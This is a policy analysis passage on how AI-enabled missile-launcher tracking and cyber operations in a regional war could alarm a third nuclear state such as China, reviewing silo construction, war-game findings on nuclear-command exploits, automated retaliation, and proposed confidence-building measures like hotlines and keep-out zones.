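China has spent money on protecting its nuclear deterrent, as a government that feared for its deterrent probably would. But the same purchases would also make sense for several reasons unrelated to AI.

Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three fields in its northern deserts. It is adding 30 silos for liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains farther south. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos, although Kristensen and colleagues could not find widespread loading in commercial satellite images. The desert fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that China chose their locations partly out of fear of those missiles.

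Silos could be a response to AI that helps find mobile launchers, because they do not depend on concealment. Chen and Zhu suggested in 2018 that a state could offset the destabilising effects of AI by hardening its silos against a first strike. But nothing shows that their report influenced China's silo construction, which began 19 months later, and in the CSIS model accurate American nuclear warheads would destroy nearly all the silos. China has also built several new bases for mobile launchers, which suggests it does not believe that AI has made them easy to find.

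Missile defence explains the growth in numbers at least as well. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* sets out the Chinese argument that an American first strike would destroy most of China's weapons, so even a few interceptors might stop the rest. In the earlier calculation, about ten of 30 surviving warheads got past the 44 American interceptors. If 60 survived, about 36 would get through. Doubling the surviving force would therefore more than triple the damage it could do, which gives China a strong reason to build more missiles even if the United States never gets better at finding them.

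This argument is much older than the current worry about AI. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, also mentions American tactical nuclear weapons, and is surprised that China did not respond sooner to the gap between the two arsenals.

National status probably matters too. In December 2012, 19 days after becoming China's leader, Xi told the generals in charge of its missiles that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power". The Japan Times (2024) reports the remark from an internal summary of the speech. Xi also told them to plan for military intervention by a "powerful enemy". Both motives, status and fear, predate Reuters' report on the Pentagon's software by more than five years.

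AI-enabled tracking probably gives China another reason to continue a nuclear build-up that it began for other purposes. Public evidence does not show how much smaller the build-up would have been without such tracking. Spending on measures that only make sense against better search, such as large numbers of decoys designed to fool image-recognition software, would be stronger evidence that China is responding to AI-enabled tracking.

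China's activity at sea is also hard to interpret. On 6 July 2026 one of its submarines fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. A larger submarine force could protect China against software that finds truck-mounted missiles. But Kristensen and colleagues think the missile fired was a JL-2. This older type cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China, and the Pentagon believes China has already replaced it on its submarines. The test may have shown that the submarine force works, but it did little to show that the force has become harder to find.

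China's most direct response to a suspected sensor came in December 2016, when it seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Chinese reports implied that the drone threatened the country's missile submarines. The seizure took place in peacetime, involved a single drone, and did not lead to fighting. Zhao and Li expect China to defend its submarines much more aggressively in a war, when an enemy navy might send many such drones to follow them.

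### Movement towards launch on warning

China appears to be moving towards launch on warning, the change in its forces that matters most for escalation. The Pentagon believes that China had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, two more than CSIS counted. China is also reportedly developing over-the-horizon radars and others designed to detect stealthy aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. The Pentagon says China's missile force practises what Chinese officers call an "early warning counterstrike".

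A Chinese report describes a November 2021 exercise in which organisers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crew to fire from where they were. The report does not specify whether the missiles were nuclear or conventional, so the exercise is only suggestive evidence about nuclear forces.

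Kristensen and colleagues do not think such evidence proves that China has changed its nuclear posture. China may want to be able to scatter its missiles and fire them quickly in a crisis without launching on a warning alone. In a report for an international meeting in April 2026, China repeated that its forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert in normal times and move to a higher one only when the Central Military Commission orders it. Corruption had also left some silo lids unable to open properly, and Xi's dismissal of senior missile officers makes him less likely to trust their successors with warheads in peacetime.

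Even a partial shift would make a regional war more dangerous. As China's warning network improves, it will detect more of a Korean war, including missiles fired at North Korean launchers near the border. Chinese officers would have to decide quickly where those missiles were going, using a system that has never been used in a nuclear crisis. A larger arsenal could make that decision easier. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders might be less likely to overreact if they were confident that many of their weapons would survive.

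## Cyber operations against nuclear command: incidents and war games

Some Chinese writings expressed the fear that the United States would target China with the cyber tools it used against North Korean missiles. This was the only fear in the Chinese writings that clearly concerned a tool built for use against another country. A state cannot judge this threat by counting the drones and missiles within reach, because distance does not limit software that breaks into networks.

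Networks also cross borders. North Korea's internet traffic has long passed through China, and since 2017 some has passed through Russia as well. A state trying to reach North Korean computers might break into Chinese or Russian ones first. Those computers carry ordinary traffic rather than launch orders, but a Chinese engineer who finds an American intruder there cannot tell whether its target is in North Korea or China.

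Shared equipment adds to the problem because a flaw that India finds in a Pakistani radar may also exist in the Chinese original. Unlike image-recognition software, an attack on that flaw needs no retraining. India would still have to get into China's network, which may be much harder than finding the flaw. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Jon Lindsay stresses how difficult it would be to gain covert control of a nuclear command system and warns that trying could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

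### From intrusion to escalation

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) applies the theory of entanglement to computer networks. It distinguishes cyber espionage, which copies data without doing damage, from cyberattacks, which corrupt data or make it unavailable. Either could help an enemy disarm a nuclear state.

A spy inside a command network might read the positions of mobile launchers at any time, while a satellite can observe them only when it passes over. In the earlier Korean example, a tool converted for use against China destroyed about nine launchers in 100. If the builder could read the positions from China's own network, it would no longer have to see and recognise the launchers, and the tool would destroy about 48 in 100. China could prevent this by not tracking its launchers after they disperse. The United States already does something similar with its missile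 submarines: only the crew knows a submarine's position on patrol.

Acton is more doubtful about attacks. To him, a permanent "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command seems fanciful, because the enemy has back-up systems and could find ways to send orders without electronics. At best, an attacker would get a "pause button" that interrupted command temporarily, which might still give the attacker time to destroy more launchers.

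A good cyberattack is also hard to notice. A state might discover one only when it tried to launch and could not. Leaders who believe their opponent is highly skilled may therefore conclude that they are under attack without any direct evidence, or blame an attack for an ordinary fault. This can be reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system breaks down by itself on one day in 100, and that an attack would have a 50 per cent chance of breaking it on any given day. An officer who thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that an attack is under way should raise that estimate to about 5 per cent after a breakdown. If a war next door had already raised the estimate to 2 per cent, the same breakdown should raise it to about 50 per cent.

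Acton identifies three further ways a state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its deterrent. It could mistake spying for an attack, since working out what hostile code can do takes time and the same access could serve either purpose. Code aimed at conventional forces could spread by accident into nuclear systems. Or the state could blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The hackers were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States, but according to the White House official Richard Clarke, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible.

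Acton was writing about two nuclear states in a confrontation, one of which might mistake a third party's hacking for the other's. The same mistakes could affect a nuclear-armed bystander. During a Korean war, the United States would have more reason than usual to spy on Chinese command networks, because it would want to know whether China was about to intervene or move its warheads. China might discover the intrusion and conclude that an attack would follow. It might also find code that India or Russia had planted years earlier, and blame the United States because of the war.

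### Would a state respond with force?

Scholars disagree about how states react when they find an intruder. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines Chinese and American leaders' views and how their cyber forces work, and concludes that nobody can dismiss the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis between the two countries. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews a larger body of evidence that suggests otherwise. Studies of many past cyber operations, conventional wars, war games and survey experiments all find that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. One suggested reason is that cyber operations don't arouse the same emotions as bombs.

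That record is reassuring about cyber operations in general, but it offers little evidence about intrusions into nuclear command, because hardly any are public. Russian specialists disagree about the danger. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov thought that the isolation of Russia's nuclear command probably protected it. Acton contrasts them with Sergey Rogov, who in 2016 called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

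### Three operations and where they spread

In March 2017 The New York Times revealed an Obama administration operation that aimed to use cyber and electronic attacks to make North Korean missile tests fail in the first seconds after launch. North Korea's Musudan missile failed in seven of its eight flight tests in 2016, which supporters of the operation saw as a sign of success. Sceptics pointed to bad manufacturing and incompetence, and the Musudan had never flown before that year.

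The failures alone do not show whether the missiles were sabotaged. If an unsabotaged missile of this kind would fail half the time, the chance of at least seven failures in eight is only about 4 per cent, which would make sabotage look likely. At a 70 per cent failure rate, the chance is about 26 per cent. A single design fault could also have caused several of the failures. In 2017 North Korea successfully flew three intercontinental missiles with a different engine, so even if sabotage worked, it did not stop the programme.

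The doubts may not have mattered much to China. The report indicated that the United States was willing to interfere with another country's missiles before launch. The United States could not have reassured China by showing it the code because, as Acton explains, hostile code stops working once the other side knows about it and repairs the flaw it exploits.

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. It also spread beyond the plant, and by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Indonesia and India had the next largest numbers. The code damaged only equipment set up like that at Natanz, so it did little harm elsewhere.

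Stuxnet had thus spread to India, a nuclear state it was not built to attack. When an Indian communications satellite lost power that year, an American security writer suggested that Stuxnet might be the cause and that China might have made it. India's space agency replied that the satellite did not contain the type of controller that Stuxnet attacks. The episode did not lead to a crisis, but it combined a satellite fault, malware that had spread beyond its target and suspicion of the wrong country.

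Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had also tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme, which probably used similar equipment to Iran's. The attempt failed because the attackers could not reach the isolated machines. This is the clearest known case of a state trying to adapt a cyber weapon built against one country for use against another.

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program, then wiped computers around the world. The victims included large American, British and French firms and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The American and British governments responded by publicly blaming Russia's armed forces, and the United States also imposed sanctions. NotPetya shows that a state can lose control of code it releases in a regional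 war. It is weak evidence of how a nuclear state would react to malicious code in its command systems, because NotPetya is not known to have reached any such systems.

### What AI changes

Skilled people could already do most of what AI systems were doing in cyber operations by late 2026, but AI does it faster, at lower cost and against many targets at once.

The increase in the number of operations matters most for a state outside the war. Suppose each operation in a regional war has a 1 per cent chance of straying into a third state's military network. The chance that at least one strays is about 10 per cent with ten operations and 63 per cent with 100. An AI system that chooses its own route through a network could also raise the risk of each operation, because it might enter machines without anyone having checked whose they were.

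Acton notes that finding out who is behind an intrusion takes time, and that in a crisis leaders may have to act before they know. AI can help investigators as well as attackers, but investigators also need intelligence about motives and people, which software cannot get by reading code.

AI that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Governments can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and nuclear commands have more reason than most organisations to do so. The danger to a third state is greatest where it uses the same product as the intended target but repairs it more slowly, as armed forces often do with old equipment. AI could also make it easier to adapt code for a new target. It does much less to help attackers gain access, the problem that defeated the version of Stuxnet aimed at North Korea. According to Schneider, land cables are the most secure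 links for command because an attacker needs physical access to them.

Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a state arranges its network. Many small, varied sensors are hard to disable together, because an attacker needs a different way into each type. But the United States and other advanced states increasingly send sensor data to a few large centres, where AI combines it. This helps the network reject a false reading from one sensor, but it also gives an attacker a more valuable target. Schneider thinks operations that corrupt data are the most likely and the most dangerous, because officers who discover a few false readings may distrust everything else on their screens. If two countries exchange warning data, false readings planted in one country's system could also reach the other's.

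### What players did with a way into nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team, usually of four to six people, acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the disputed region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

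The organisers randomly varied whether a team had an "exploit" against the enemy's nuclear command and whether it knew that the enemy had one against its own. The exploit would probably stop the other side from launching for an unknown length of time. Schneider and colleagues admit that a cyber weapon this powerful is unlikely to exist. They chose it because if it had no effect on the players, a weaker one would not either.

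| What the team had | On nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Players with an exploit and players with a vulnerability had received the same warnings of uncertainty, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Many regarded an attack on nuclear command as a mild option because it was secret and killed nobody.

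The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty of them relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes, and four did not use it.

Chance could explain some of these differences more easily than others. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly six teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did roughly three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would be in the half of teams that had one is less than one in 500. But a split between those two groups at least as uneven as six to three would happen by chance about half the time, so the game does not show that a team's own vulnerability made it less likely to use nuclear weapons. The gap in alert rates in the first crisis could also be due to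 chance.

The vulnerable teams are the most relevant to the three-state problem, because a third state would be in a similar position. None of the vulnerable teams without an exploit used nuclear weapons, although theories of crisis instability predict that vulnerable teams would be the most likely to strike first. In the second crisis, the vulnerable teams were also the least likely to put their forces on alert. About 60 per cent of their players in the first crisis, and 48 per cent in the second, said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

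The teams' other precautions were less reassuring. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams with a vulnerability gave lower commanders authority to launch or handed the decision to an automatic system. One team, which also had an exploit, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network, and planned to tell the enemy about this order. In a real crisis, a mistake about who had entered a network, or why, could then cause a nuclear war.

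In the war games, the players most willing to endanger the other side's deterrent were those who thought they had found a safe way to do it. A state that built a cyber tool for use against North Korea, and believes it would also work against China, might therefore rely on it in a later crisis, even if nobody had tested it against Chinese systems.

### Automatic retaliation

A state that fears losing its command network could build a system that retaliates even if the leadership cannot give the order. The Soviet Union had one, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A hacker who cut the link would not have triggered this process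 unless the system had also detected signs of an explosion.

The automatic strike in North Korea's 2022 law has a lower threshold because it does not require a nuclear explosion first. Garlauskas, Park and Imai (2026), in *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia*, interpret the law as authority that Kim Jong Un has delegated in advance, and they think the planned strike is unlikely to be limited. If North Korea means what the law says, a builder that hacked its nuclear command might cause the attack it was trying to prevent.

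Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would also make a nuclear threat more persuasive. They asked 800 members of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, first vaguely and then with an explicit nuclear threat. For half the respondents, Putin would decide whether to carry out the explicit threat, and for the rest, a computer would.

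With the computer in charge, people put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and were more opposed to defying the threat. In a second survey, of about 1,060 people, the scenario left out the statement that the computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

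The third survey covered 117 members of the British Parliament. They put the chance that Russia would carry out an explicit threat at 39 per cent with automation and 38 or 39 per cent without, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down when facing a machine.

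These results suggest that automation offers a small and inconsistent advantage in a confrontation. They do not show that a state would automate its forces after discovering a hacker, because no respondent had to make that choice. The surveys also concern a country trying to frighten NATO out of defending an ally. A third state would more likely want to keep its weapons usable while staying out of the war, and an automatic system could be a liability there. In the first survey, the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, by over 13 percentage points, but the MPs did not see a significant difference.

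### Games with a third nuclear state

No public war game or survey experiment appears to test whether a nuclear state would fear a cyber or AI tool built for use against another state. Several games involve similar situations but don't test this.

The Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* describes two Guardian Tiger exercises, which together had more than 60 participants. In the first, set in 2030, North Korea attacked South Korea, the United States prepared cyber operations, and China sent troops, aircraft and ships into and around North Korea to limit what the Americans could do. In one version, the American team used North Korea's mobile phone system to warn officials against nuclear use, and the North Korean government shut the network down. Chinese forces were already in the country, but they did not join the fighting, even after North Korea had struck a naval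 base with a nuclear weapon and the United States and South Korea had responded with conventional weapons.

Nothing in the account of that exercise suggests that the team playing China worried about China's own nuclear weapons, but this is poor evidence that a real Chinese government would not worry. The team belonged to the group running the exercise, and the organisers had designed it to examine limited nuclear attacks and wars with two enemies at once.

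Other games leave out an essential part of the problem. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026) describes a game with simultaneous crises involving Russia and North Korea, designed to explore whether one adversary would take advantage of a war with the other. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyses 425 three-player games in which only two players had nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson had AI systems play a border dispute between two nuclear states and were surprised by how little it escalated.

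A suitable experiment would have each team lead a nuclear-armed country bordering a war in which it is not fighting. Half the teams, chosen at random, would be told that a tool being used in that war might also work against their own command network. The organisers could then compare how often the two groups dispersed launchers, raised their alert level or delegated launch authority. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in alerts from 28 to 41 per cent, the size of the largest gap in Schneider and colleagues' first crisis, they would need about 210 teams in each group. At five players per team, that is about 2,100 people, well over three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited in two years.

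### Players and leaders

War games have some advantages over surveys as a guide to how leaders would decide, because players argue for hours and have to agree on a plan. Schneider told The Record that her games are "like a National Security Council sitting around a table". In one of the 2023 games, a team overruled and removed its head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

Surveys and war games can produce different results. Reddie and Goldblum used both to test whether adding low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons to an arsenal made escalation more likely. In the survey it did, but the effect was weaker in the game. An effect found in a survey about automated threats might also shrink if respondents had to debate their decisions and deal with the consequences for a few hours.

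Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which the public and officials responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. However, other studies have found relatively large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, and the MPs' doubts about Russian threats are one example. In Schneider and colleagues' game, only 16 per cent of players described themselves as nuclear experts.

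The cyber game also left out much of what a leader would face. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, so a team that attacked the enemy's command never saw whether the enemy panicked. The second crisis began the same way regardless of what a team had done in the first. Real leaders would have intelligence reports, a history with the other government and perhaps a telephone line to it, and their mistakes could kill people. These differences could make them more careful or more frightened than the players.

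The players' nationality also limits how well the cyber game can predict China's behaviour. Americans made up 71 per cent of the players, and none of the twelve sessions took place in China. If Americans played the Chinese leadership in a three-state game, the results would reflect how Americans expect China to react, which is the judgement a builder might get wrong.

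## Confidence-building measures agreed and proposed

A builder unsure how China would react to a tool could tell China what the tool is for and ask which uses would alarm it. These are confidence-building measures, which Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and could reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. By December 2026, governments had agreed on several such measures for AI or for nuclear weapons, but none covered a tool that one state builds for use against a second state and that a third state fears.

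### What states have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is the commitment closest to the subject of this report. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step. Beijing has since been less specific. Saalman points out that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to broader wording about human control of "relevant weapon systems". After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's account of the talks said that AI must stay under human control. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty broadly accept human control of nuclear use but have never formally declared it together.

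More countries have taken part in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first summit's Call to Action, in 2023, has 58 signatories. In 2024, 63 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action that calls for human control over nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among them, but China and India endorsed neither text. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

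Some non-nuclear states dislike the promise of human control for a different reason, which is that it might legitimise nuclear use as long as a person gave the order. Their officials' worries led the United States to leave the promise out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, with the United States and Russia voting against it.

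New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. It had also barred each country from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The announcement from China's state news agency, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), refers only to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. Before the November round in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two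 sides would share methods of testing AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Lonergan stresses that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "Declaration toward Peace" in Shenzhen. It repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks without setting a date. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, counts four broad areas of agreement, including UN reform and fuel production, but no arms reductions. China has always rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports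 that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The promised dialogue could cover AI tools built for regional wars, but South Korea, Israel and India, which might build such tools, would not take part.

### What human control leaves out

The three-state problem would remain even if every nuclear state kept the 2024 promise. The promise does not restrict software that finds missile launchers in Korea, because that software is not involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it could still give Chinese leaders, who are in full control of their weapons, a reason to disperse launchers, bring out warheads or fire.

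The promise also restricts something that governments did not much want to do. A November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and giving less priority to its use in nuclear forces. Those first three uses are the ones that could worry a third state.

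Other critics also consider human control insufficient. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) points out that AI already supports intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and can therefore shape what leaders believe in a crisis. It mainly warns that a state's AI could mislead that state's own leaders. In a three-state crisis, another state's AI could also alarm leaders, even if they used none themselves.

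Two proposals are more ambitious but would still allow a state to use AI to guide conventional missiles towards another state's mobile nuclear launchers. The Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued in July 2026, calls for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems. China has long favoured a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

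Human control helps at the last stage, when the decision to launch is made. If China had automated its retaliation, a false alarm about a Korean tool could lead to a launch before anyone had called the tool's builder.

### Pledges not to attack or enter nuclear command

James Acton has proposed that the United States, Russia and China agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Su and colleagues want states to ensure that drones and loitering munitions are not used against nuclear infrastructure, and General Chauhan reached a similar conclusion about India and Pakistan.

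Two agreements serve as precedents. Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of civil nuclear sites that they have promised not to attack. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that forces operating near each other in peacetime would not interfere with command networks in ways that could cause harm. Neither agreement protects nuclear command in wartime.

A physical attack is easy to detect, so a state would usually know if another had broken a pledge not to carry one out. Checking that nobody has entered a network is much harder. Suppose, as an invented example, that China has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding any one piece of hostile code in its command networks. If a builder had planted ten pieces, China would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year. A pledge might therefore discourage widespread intrusion, but it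 would do much less to stop a single careful operation that planted only one.

A US pledge not to attack Chinese networks would still allow spying on them, which China could mistake for a breach. A pledge not to enter them would be clearer but would restrict the United States much more, because in a Korean war it would want to spy on Chinese command networks and might have to reach North Korean computers through Chinese ones.

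A builder also cannot avoid a system without knowing that a third state's nuclear forces rely on it. China could list such systems, but the list would show an enemy what to attack. It might be safer for China to name only a few large, well-known facilities, such as warning radars, and leave out everything that depends on secrecy. China could also more easily believe a pledge to avoid these facilities, because it would soon notice an attack on them.

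### Satellites and shared systems

In 2021, Acton and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment proposed keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites, which include many of those used for missile warning and nuclear communications. States would agree not to move their satellites within a set distance of another participant's.

Outsiders can check this measure unusually well because ground-based telescopes and radars track objects in orbit. If the zone extended 100 kilometres from the satellite and an intruder approached at 10 metres a second, the owner would have almost three hours to ask questions or move the satellite. A faster approach would leave less time but be harder to explain as an accident.

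The builder would give up close inspection of other countries' satellites and one way of disabling them. In return, a third state could see for itself that no foreign satellite was near its own. The zone would not stop ground-launched missiles, lasers, radio jamming or cyberattacks, and it would not restrict software that searches for launchers.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems would address the risk of damage to shared equipment more directly. A state could build satellites that carry only nuclear orders, or stop assigning nuclear and conventional missions to the same missile brigade. The third state would have to do most of this work, while the builder would give up very little.

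Separating nuclear from conventional systems has serious drawbacks. The state building the AI may be more willing to attack a satellite if it knows that the satellite carries no nuclear messages, and an enemy planning a first strike would know which satellites to attack first. China may also value the uncertainty about which of its DF-26 missiles are nuclear, and would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors verify that it had separated them from the conventional ones.

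*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that make its systems more resilient and so less tempting to attack. A state can do this without other states' agreement. If China likewise had spare communication links, it would have less reason to panic when a regional war cut one of them.

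### Notice and briefings

In 2018, Acton, Li and Zhao proposed that Russia and the United States give notice before massing ships or aircraft near each other's strategic sites. This proposal could also cover drones that hunt launchers. Su and colleagues suggest modelling rules for provocative uses of military AI on Cold War agreements about dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* lists missile launch notifications and advance notice of large exercises among the measures governments could adapt.

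Launch notifications work because other countries can see the launch and compare it with the notice, but they cannot see a software update. Perry World House argues that how fast AI develops matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it, so agreements made now could remain useful for years. That is true of drones, weapons and trained crews, which change slowly, but less true of a drone's software, which the builder could replace in minutes. Notice should therefore cover what the third state can observe, such as the number of drones and where they fly.

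A state building AI to hunt missile launchers in a war with North Korea could offer China a briefing. It could show China four things, each of which might also reach North Korea.

| What the builder shows | What China could learn | What North Korea could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The number, range and bases of its drones and missiles | The most launchers this force could destroy | Which bases to attack |
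| A line near the border that the drones will not cross | Whether they can reach Chinese launchers | Where to hide its own launchers |
| The types of vehicle the software can recognise | Whether Chinese launchers are on the list | Which of its launchers are not on the list |
| The software's results on pictures chosen by China | How well this version recognises Chinese launchers | Which disguises work, if China tests them |

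The list of vehicles would be weak evidence, because China could not tell whether it was complete. A live test would be more convincing, but the builder might bring a deliberately weakened version of the software. China would also need to supply pictures of its own launchers. Pictures from military parades would show China little about how the software handled launchers hidden in a forest, while secret pictures would give the builder the training data it lacked.

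Where the drones fly would matter more to China than how good the software is. In the earlier calculation, which kept the drones out of China, perfect recognition raised the number of Chinese launchers destroyed from nine in 100 to only 14. If the drones could operate over China as freely as over North Korea, the tool would destroy about 46 in 100, even with the same software. China could use radar to check, at least partly, whether the drones were keeping their distance.

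A line on the map that drones may not cross would, however, make it harder for the builder to find North Korea's launchers. Measured in straight segments, North Korea's border with China is roughly 700 kilometres long. If the drones stayed 50 kilometres from the border, North Korea could hide launchers in a strip of about 35,000 square kilometres, more than a quarter of the country. CSIS reported in 2025 that North Korea already has a base for long-range missiles about 27 kilometres from China.

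The builder could instead tell China about each flight into the strip shortly beforehand. The information would soon be out of date, but if China passed it to North Korea at once, North Korean crews could stay in their tunnels until the drones had left. China might keep it secret, since it does not want a nuclear war next door, but the builder would have to plan for a leak.

The most useful briefing to China would cover the number and range of the weapons and include a promise that the drones would never cross China's border. Pyongyang would learn little that it could not already guess. China might refuse to attend, as it did over THAAD, but the state building the drones could make the promise publicly, and China could check it by radar. The promise would not restrict American satellites and long-range missiles, so China would still doubt what they were doing.

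### Limits on sensors and training data

A builder could also promise not to photograph a third state's missile areas or train software on its launchers. No government appears to have proposed this for a regional tool. Su and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that states agree on procedures for activities that could be destabilising. They give two examples: an Australian, British and American test of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese radar satellite, thought to carry AI processors, that photographed a US Navy base in Virginia. In both examples, the state being watched is the intended target rather than a third state.

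Some states could accept such limits more easily than others. South Korea could probably leave Chinese launchers out of its training data without weakening its defence against North Korea. The United States, which worries China more, considers China's nuclear forces a threat in their own right and would be very unlikely to stop watching them.

China could not check either promise, because observers on the ground cannot tell which images a satellite's operator keeps. Pictures of Chinese launchers are already public, so even a builder that kept its word could add them later. The builder could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the approved program, which they could use later to confirm that a drone was running that version. Inspectors would need access to the drones, and the check would not show what was on other computers.

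A limit built into the drone would be somewhat better. The manufacturer could program it to turn back before the border, and China could see whether it did. But if the drone lost its satellite navigation or the enemy fed it a false position, it might cross the border anyway.

### Hotlines and incident reports

If a third state's warning system fails or a strange drone appears, its leaders need to be able to ask the builder what is happening. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for operations involving AI, which they think could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. The Quincy Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours military restraint, wants Washington to reinvigorate its existing direct lines to Russia and China. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

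A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union contains much of what a three-state hotline would need. Each promised to tell the other immediately if it saw signs of interference with its warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. China and the United States could adopt the same rule for the channel they agreed on in 2026. That channel would need to reach military officers who know what the builder's forces are doing, as well as officials who deal with commercial AI.

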